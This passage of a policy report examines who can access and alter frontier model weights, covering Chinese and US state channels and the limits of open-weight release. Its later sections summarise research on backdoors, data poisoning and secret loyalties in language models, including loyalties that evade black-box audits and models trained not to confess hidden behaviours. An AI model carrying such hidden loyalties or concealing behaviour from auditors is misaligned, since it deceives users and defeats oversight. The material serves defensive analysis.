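The regulator can also investigate individual companies. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had forwarded users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to press reports that InternetUA (2026) relayed. Such an inquiry would presumably involve the companies' internal logs.

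A newer channel concerns release. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, as reported by Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. An account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV explained how the rules would treat large models:

- China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and restrict models trained on "important data".
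- The list also sets thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten.
- Companies could still serve foreign customers through APIs, apps and websites.

According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and it isn't known what they gave the ministries. To apply the rule on core data, officials would need to learn a good deal about how a company trained its model, but they would not need a copy of the weights. The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November.

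### Party committees and state shareholders

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party activities, and the party's charter calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. Large technology companies such as Huawei and ByteDance have party committees. The charter gives party organizations in private firms a general role in guiding the company to obey the law and supporting its development, but it doesn't give them login credentials or a right to approve changes to a model.

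A party committee's influence depends on who belongs to it. If its secretary is also a senior executive, a party instruction can reach engineers as an ordinary order from management, and the access log would record only the engineer who carried it out. There is no confirmed public case of a party committee using its position to obtain or alter a frontier model, but outsiders would be unlikely to learn of one.

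State shareholdings give officials a more formal position. Since 2021, a state-backed entity has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said the stake was for obtaining news licences in China. Several city governments have also invested in Zhipu through state funds. A director can ask for reports and vote on policy, but a shareholding doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a copy of a model's weights.

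Officials can influence a company's ownership without buying shares. In early 2025 the provincial government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, began screening potential investors before they could meet management, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The Chinese government also ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus for about $2 billion, InternetUA reported. These measures keep foreigners away from Chinese technology, but they also leave founders more dependent on the state's goodwill when an official asks for something.

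### Control over staff travel

Travel restrictions are the best-documented form of state pressure on individual AI researchers, though most of the evidence comes from unnamed people. The first reported case was at DeepSeek, where executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely, according to three people familiar with the company cited in Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. NDTV's account of the same report said that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, held their passports. The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the restrictions.

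By May 2026 other private companies were asking leading engineers for their passports. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the reason given was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Some engineers were told this was company policy and others that it was government guidance. That month Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies whose top staff needed approval to leave China.

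In September, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some founders and executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. Chinese officials had not confirmed this by 1 October, according to 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*.

New exit rules took effect on 15 September, and 吳 describes them as a legal basis for further restrictions. Their text is narrower than the practice Bloomberg reported. Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026) allows the authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) conclude that officials may not restrict someone solely because of their job or employer. They also distinguish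 an employer's custody of passports from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce.

Article 4 doesn't mention relatives or set up a general system of prior approval. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the authorities are relying on other rules or on informal pressure. The person affected may struggle to find out which, because Article 6 lets officials withhold their reasons when an explanation could affect national security.

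These restrictions are a kind of insider threat programme, run partly by the state, that makes it harder for a researcher to take a model or its methods to a foreign competitor. But they also give officials leverage over the people who have access to the weights. An engineer whose family needs permission for a holiday would have an extra reason to comply with an improper request.

### Claims of military and state links

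American officials have made several claims about Chinese developers' links with the state. Some are on the record, while others rest on unnamed people or leaked documents:

| Developer | Claim | Who made it | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | It sends American users' data to China over infrastructure connected to a state telecoms company | The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in a published report, April 2025 | No immediate comment |
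| DeepSeek | It willingly supports military and intelligence work and appears more than 150 times in military procurement records | An unnamed senior State Department official, quoted by Reuters, June 2025 | Did not answer Reuters' questions |
| Zhipu | Its research helps to modernise the Chinese military | The Commerce Department, on the record, January 2025 | Said the claim had no factual basis |
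| Tencent | It is a "Chinese military company" | The Defense Department, on the record, January 2025 | Called its listing a mistake |
| Alibaba | It gives the military customer data and technical help | A White House memo that the Financial Times obtained, November 2025 | Denied it |

An official designation shows that a government department formally backs a claim, but most of the evidence behind these designations is not public. Reuters could not verify the unnamed official's account of DeepSeek. The procurement records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an army unit can download and use DeepSeek's open models without the company's help. Willing support from DeepSeek would be more significant, but the official gave no public proof of it.

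The claims mostly concern users' data and services to the armed forces. None involves Chinese officials taking a developer's weights or having staff secretly alter a model. In early 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to concerns about DeepSeek by saying that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, a denial that doesn't cover collection or storage that the law allows.

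DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) calls the Chinese government's ability to compel companies "unique" because it combines legal and extra-legal power. It says the government could use this ability to get access to data or to have a product changed. This broader argument doesn't depend on proof about one company, and it supports treating state access at Chinese developers as a serious possibility, but it can't show how often officials use their power.

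### How American channels compare

The US government can also compel AI companies to cooperate. The FBI can use a National Security Letter to demand certain customer records and forbid the company to mention the request. Foreign intelligence law lets agencies require communications providers to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. Neither power is designed for obtaining model weights, but a search warrant or subpoena could cover them.

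The US government also required disclosures about insider access itself. An executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report who possessed the model weights and how the developers protected them. The reports went to the government rather than the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The clearest case of a government changing who inside a developer may use a model happened in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United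 States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that night.

People who had been authorised insiders that morning could therefore no longer lawfully use their employer's newest models. No one could have predicted this from Anthropic's published access rules. Although the order didn't give the government a copy of the weights, it shows how quickly an official decision can override a company's own list of approved people.

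The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded the department.

A US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. As with China's pre-release testing, a company may find it unwise to refuse a formally voluntary request.

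#### Courts, publicity and refusal

The United States and China differ most in what a company can do after it receives a government demand. American companies have sued over National Security Letters and the secrecy orders attached to them, as Tanner pointed out. US surveillance law also requires safeguards such as prior authorisation and reports to the legislature, according to the Asan Institute. China's Intelligence Law allows complaints about officials who exceed their powers, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it.

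A company in the United States can successfully refuse a government demand, even one backed by a court order. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and the government dropped its demand after it found another way to unlock the phone. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly fought a security agency's demand.

The difference is smaller for export controls. American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on court review, and wilful violations can lead to prison. Anthropic could object but at first had little practical choice but to comply. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

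The US government was not very open about the order either. It had not published the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) analysed the case, and the public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the pre-release framework. The main American advantage in this case was that the company could tell people about the order, and lawyers and journalists could criticise the government for it. A Chinese company that received a comparable intelligence request would be legally required to keep it secret.

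### What a useful disclosure would contain

Most access controls are designed to stop people from acting without authority, but an official with legal power over a company can act through its authorised staff. If an agency orders the chief executive to provide a copy of the weights, two engineers can approve the export and the system can log it correctly without anyone breaking the access policy. A two-person rule would still help if an official privately pressured a single engineer, because a colleague would have to take part.

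A developer could nevertheless publish facts that would help readers judge the risk:

- the number of government requests each year, with separate counts for users' data, weights, unreleased models and changes to a model's behaviour
- how many of them it refused, narrowed or challenged
- whether any official, party representative or state-appointed director has an account on its internal systems
- what it gives regulators for registration or testing, and whether this has ever included weights
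- who must approve a government request, and whether a lawyer reviews each one in writing

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish counts of government requests for customers' data, and US law lets companies report the number of national security demands in broad ranges. These reports have no category for requests for model weights or for changes to a model. Adding one would take little work, and even a zero would be informative, because readers would notice if a company later stopped reporting zero.

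Chinese developers probably could not publish a count of intelligence requests without breaking the law. They could still describe their routine dealings with regulators, such as how many inspections they had and whether officials used a test account or received files. Their joint safety commitments don't include this. Publishing these details would give customers only a partial account, since the requests that worried customers most would still be missing.

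## Does open-weight release make insider controls irrelevant?

An employee gains nothing by stealing a model that the public can already download. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models, and Meta and Amazon published some of theirs in 2026. If open release makes insider controls unnecessary, it matters much less that these companies have written so little about staff access.

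### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights seldom discuss insiders, but their main argument and the main worry about insiders both concern concentrated power. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary so that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of" companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In his August 2026 essay, he added that new ideas rarely come from established institutions alone, so society gains by giving capable tools to everyone.

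In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made a more commercial case for open-weight models in a joint letter, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They argued that a few closed models could become single points of failure, that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They also admitted "real and distinct risks" because a developer can't recall published weights and modified copies are hard to trace.

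There is a serious case that open-weight release reduces the risk from insiders. A spy would gain nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download. An employee with a version that never refuses would have no special advantage, because anyone who downloads the model can usually train the refusals away. A small group that wanted to use AI to seize control of a company or a country would face opponents with the same model. Anyone could also examine the weights for a hidden loyalty, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model.

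Some critics reject the choice between "open" and "safe" AI. Scott (2026) argued in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the industry's apparently opposed positions lead to the same future. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Fortune (2026), said Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to pause advanced AI instead.

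Open-weight release could make insider controls irrelevant only if the public got the same model as the developer's staff, at about the same time. Developers often don't release their models that way.

### The months before release

Every open-weight model starts out closed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline. For the twelve days in between, customers could use the model but not copy it, and Moonshot's staff must have had it for some time before sales began.

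Suppose, for illustration, that a developer releases a new open model every six months, two months after it finishes training each one. For four months of each year, its staff would have a model that outsiders can't get.

The share of the year is the delay divided by the time between releases, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Illustrative case | Time between releases | Delay before release | Share of the year when insiders have something outsiders lack |
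|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 months | 2 months | One third |
| The model is already useful a month before training ends | 6 months | 3 months | Half |
| The developer tests for longer | 6 months | 4 months | Two thirds |
| The developer releases models more often | 3 months | 2 months | Two thirds |
| The developer never releases its strongest model | Any | No release | All of it |

Longer safety testing increases the share, so an open-weight developer that tests for longer has more need of insider controls. Faster progress also increases the share unless the developer shortens the delay before release.

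The example doesn't measure how much better the unreleased model is than anything the public can use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the day Moonshot published it matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. So in late October, Moonshot's staff probably had little general ability available to them that Anthropic's customers lacked. But they had a model they could run without another company's filters, account checks or logs, which is what someone planning a crime would want.

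### The models that stay closed

By late 2026 developers had settled into roughly three patterns:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights of leading models | Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Zhipu (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash), Alibaba (Qwen3.8) |
| Publish some strong models and keep others closed | Meta (Muse Spark Open is open, the main Muse Spark versions are closed), Amazon (Ergo is open, Nova is closed) |
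| Keep their strongest models closed | xAI, ByteDance, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

In September, Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. The July letter didn't oblige its signatories to release the weights of their best models. OpenAI signed it and still keeps its strongest models closed, and Microsoft signed although its safety framework is partly about keeping weights secret.

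#### How far open models trail

Raschka measured the gap in days. For each open model, he found the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the subject. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average overall gap at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is wider in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models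 are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open model, still trailed by at least half a year.

The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, intentionally or not, so the private results may be the better guide.

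All these figures start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If, again for illustration, a closed developer finished its model two months before releasing it, adding those two months to the 64-day gap on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out would give its staff that level of ability about four months before anyone could download it. If the developer also has a stronger unreleased model, as Anthropic did in August 2026, the lead is longer still.

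A lead of several months can matter a great deal. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it restricted access to trusted cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). An insider who misused Mythos Preview in those five months could have looked for the same flaws to exploit, and Zhipu's later release of GLM-5.3 would not have undone any damage.

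### What a download leaves out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its staff lose most of the advantage they had from running it without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, had safeguards that allowed help with developing exploits.

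In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone at Zhipu with a version of GLM-5.3 that never refuses could do little that a determined downloader couldn't. A version with extra training in dangerous subjects, like the one Meta's framework calls for before an open release, would give an insider a larger advantage, so it still needs protection after the ordinary model is published.

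Training methods and data usually stay secret as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. The data and code would help a competitor that can already run the released model build its next one, so releasing the weights does not reduce an employee's incentive to take those files. xAI accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking files of this kind.

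Many people also use open models through the developer's own service, as Willison did when he tried Kimi K3.1 Pro. Staff who run that service may be able to read conversations, edit the model's hidden instructions or replace the weights with an altered copy. The two unapproved changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 would have been just as easy to make if xAI had published the model's weights.

The conversations are valuable in their own right. Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead of open ones by training directly on users' feedback.

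Finally, anyone who downloads a model needs machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about thirty H100 chips of the kind that Azure rents out. A company or a university could afford to run one copy. Moonshot's staff can presumably run many copies at once, and an insider with permission to use a large cluster could use thousands of them for a private project. Open release gives outsiders the model but not the machines to run it at that scale, so records of who uses the developer's own machines remain important.

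### A hidden change reaches every downloader

In information security, confidentiality means keeping something secret, and integrity means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. A developer that publishes its weights gives up their confidentiality but still needs to protect their integrity. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, says integrity gets too little attention.

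Banerjee, who writes for the institute's computing policy newsletter, distinguishes three ways to subvert a model. An attacker could give it a general political bias, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) or, most sophisticated of the three, a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed, deliberately instilled tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The model might act on this loyalty only when it meets a narrow trigger, or it might look for opportunities in every conversation.

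Company leaders are among the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty in a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an AI company executive and a hostile state among those a model might secretly serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that senior executives and technical leads are well placed to do this because they can reach the training systems, use models without safeguards and get around security and monitoring rules.

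There is no confirmed case of a developer's staff planting a loyalty in a frontier model. The nearest public example is Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and resulted from the model identifying xAI as its developer. Even if xAI's explanation is right, the case shows what a loyalty could look like in a product used by millions of people.

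Insider tampering is harder to undo in an open-weight model. If an insider alters the model before release, everyone who downloads it gets the change, and models built on it may inherit the change too. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch, whereas it can replace a closed model for everyone as soon as it discovers the tampering.

On the other hand, everyone who downloads an open model can get the same file and check that it matches other people's. An insider therefore can't give one customer a special version or quietly change the model a month later, as they could with a hosted service. Downloaders can also test the file for as long as they like, though this helps only to the extent that the tests work.

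#### How easily someone could plant a hidden behaviour

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much training data an attacker would need to control. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents designed to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

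One employee could slip 250 documents into a collection of many millions, so controls on who can add data matter even for the largest models. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour for a backdoor to trigger. Later training on clean data gradually weakened a second backdoor the team tried, and the largest model tested was tiny by 2026 standards.

Planting a loyalty is harder than planting a simple trigger, but it is possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-2.5 model to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only when a user already seemed to hold extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met these conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about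 other politicians.

The two researchers then tried to detect the loyalty as an outside auditor might, by talking to the models and studying their answers. Five standard techniques never exposed it when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When the auditor did know the politician, the best technique worked only 17% of the time.

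Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate the danger of 100 randomly chosen training examples. When one example in eight was harmful, seven got the worst rating, and five of those were harmful. When only one in 32 was harmful, three got the worst rating, and one of those was harmful. Finding one harmful example would be enough to start an investigation. But the samples were small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a cleverer attacker could design training data that looks innocent.

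#### What outsiders can detect in the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can study its internal calculations as well as its answers, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor scanner that uses this access. It looks for signs such as attention unusually concentrated on a few words, and for fragments of the attacker's training data that the model has memorised. The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but it needs the model files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

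*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. This is the best evidence that open release helps expose tampering. But the tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied behaviour. A loyalty that adapts to each conversation would be even harder to detect.

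Newer methods may give an investigator a useful hint but not the whole answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a special format. The method's top-ranked phrases resembled the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a broader test. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and had up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and just over 50% with the best tools. Ordinary questioning often failed to reveal certain behaviours, including secret loyalty.

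The best tools in that test worked by generating many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall. Having the weights therefore helps auditors less than the argument for open release implies, at least with the methods of early 2026.

None of these studies covers a frontier model that a well-funded insider has altered, so they can't show how often a real attempt would succeed. Together they suggest that checking the training data is a better defence than examining the finished model. For most open models, only the developer can check the data, because it doesn't release it. People who download the weights have to trust the company's account of how it made them.

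### Which of the six questions still matter

Anyone can copy a model once its weights are published, but the public still needs to know who can change the next model before release. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers apply strict access rules to the whole training process, "including for executives". None of the Chinese developers that publish leading models has described such a rule, and the security duties in the EU's Code no longer apply once the weights are public.

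Zuckerberg's proposed independent board at Meta would not close this gap either. According to Axios, the board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, but the danger from insiders comes largely from what happens before release.

| Question | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Hardly matters for reading the published file; still matters for changing a model before release and for every unreleased version |
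| What stops those people from copying them? | No longer matters for the published file; still matters for unreleased models, specially trained test versions, code and data |
| Who may use unreleased models, and what logs does that use leave? | Matters as much as before |
| Which actions need a second person? | Approval for exporting the published file becomes pointless; approval for changes to training data, final weights and the hosted service matters more |
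| Do the rules bind executives? | Matters as much as before, because senior people are well placed to order or hide a change |
| Does anyone outside the company check? | Anyone can test the published model, but an outsider still needs the company's cooperation to check its training data and access records |
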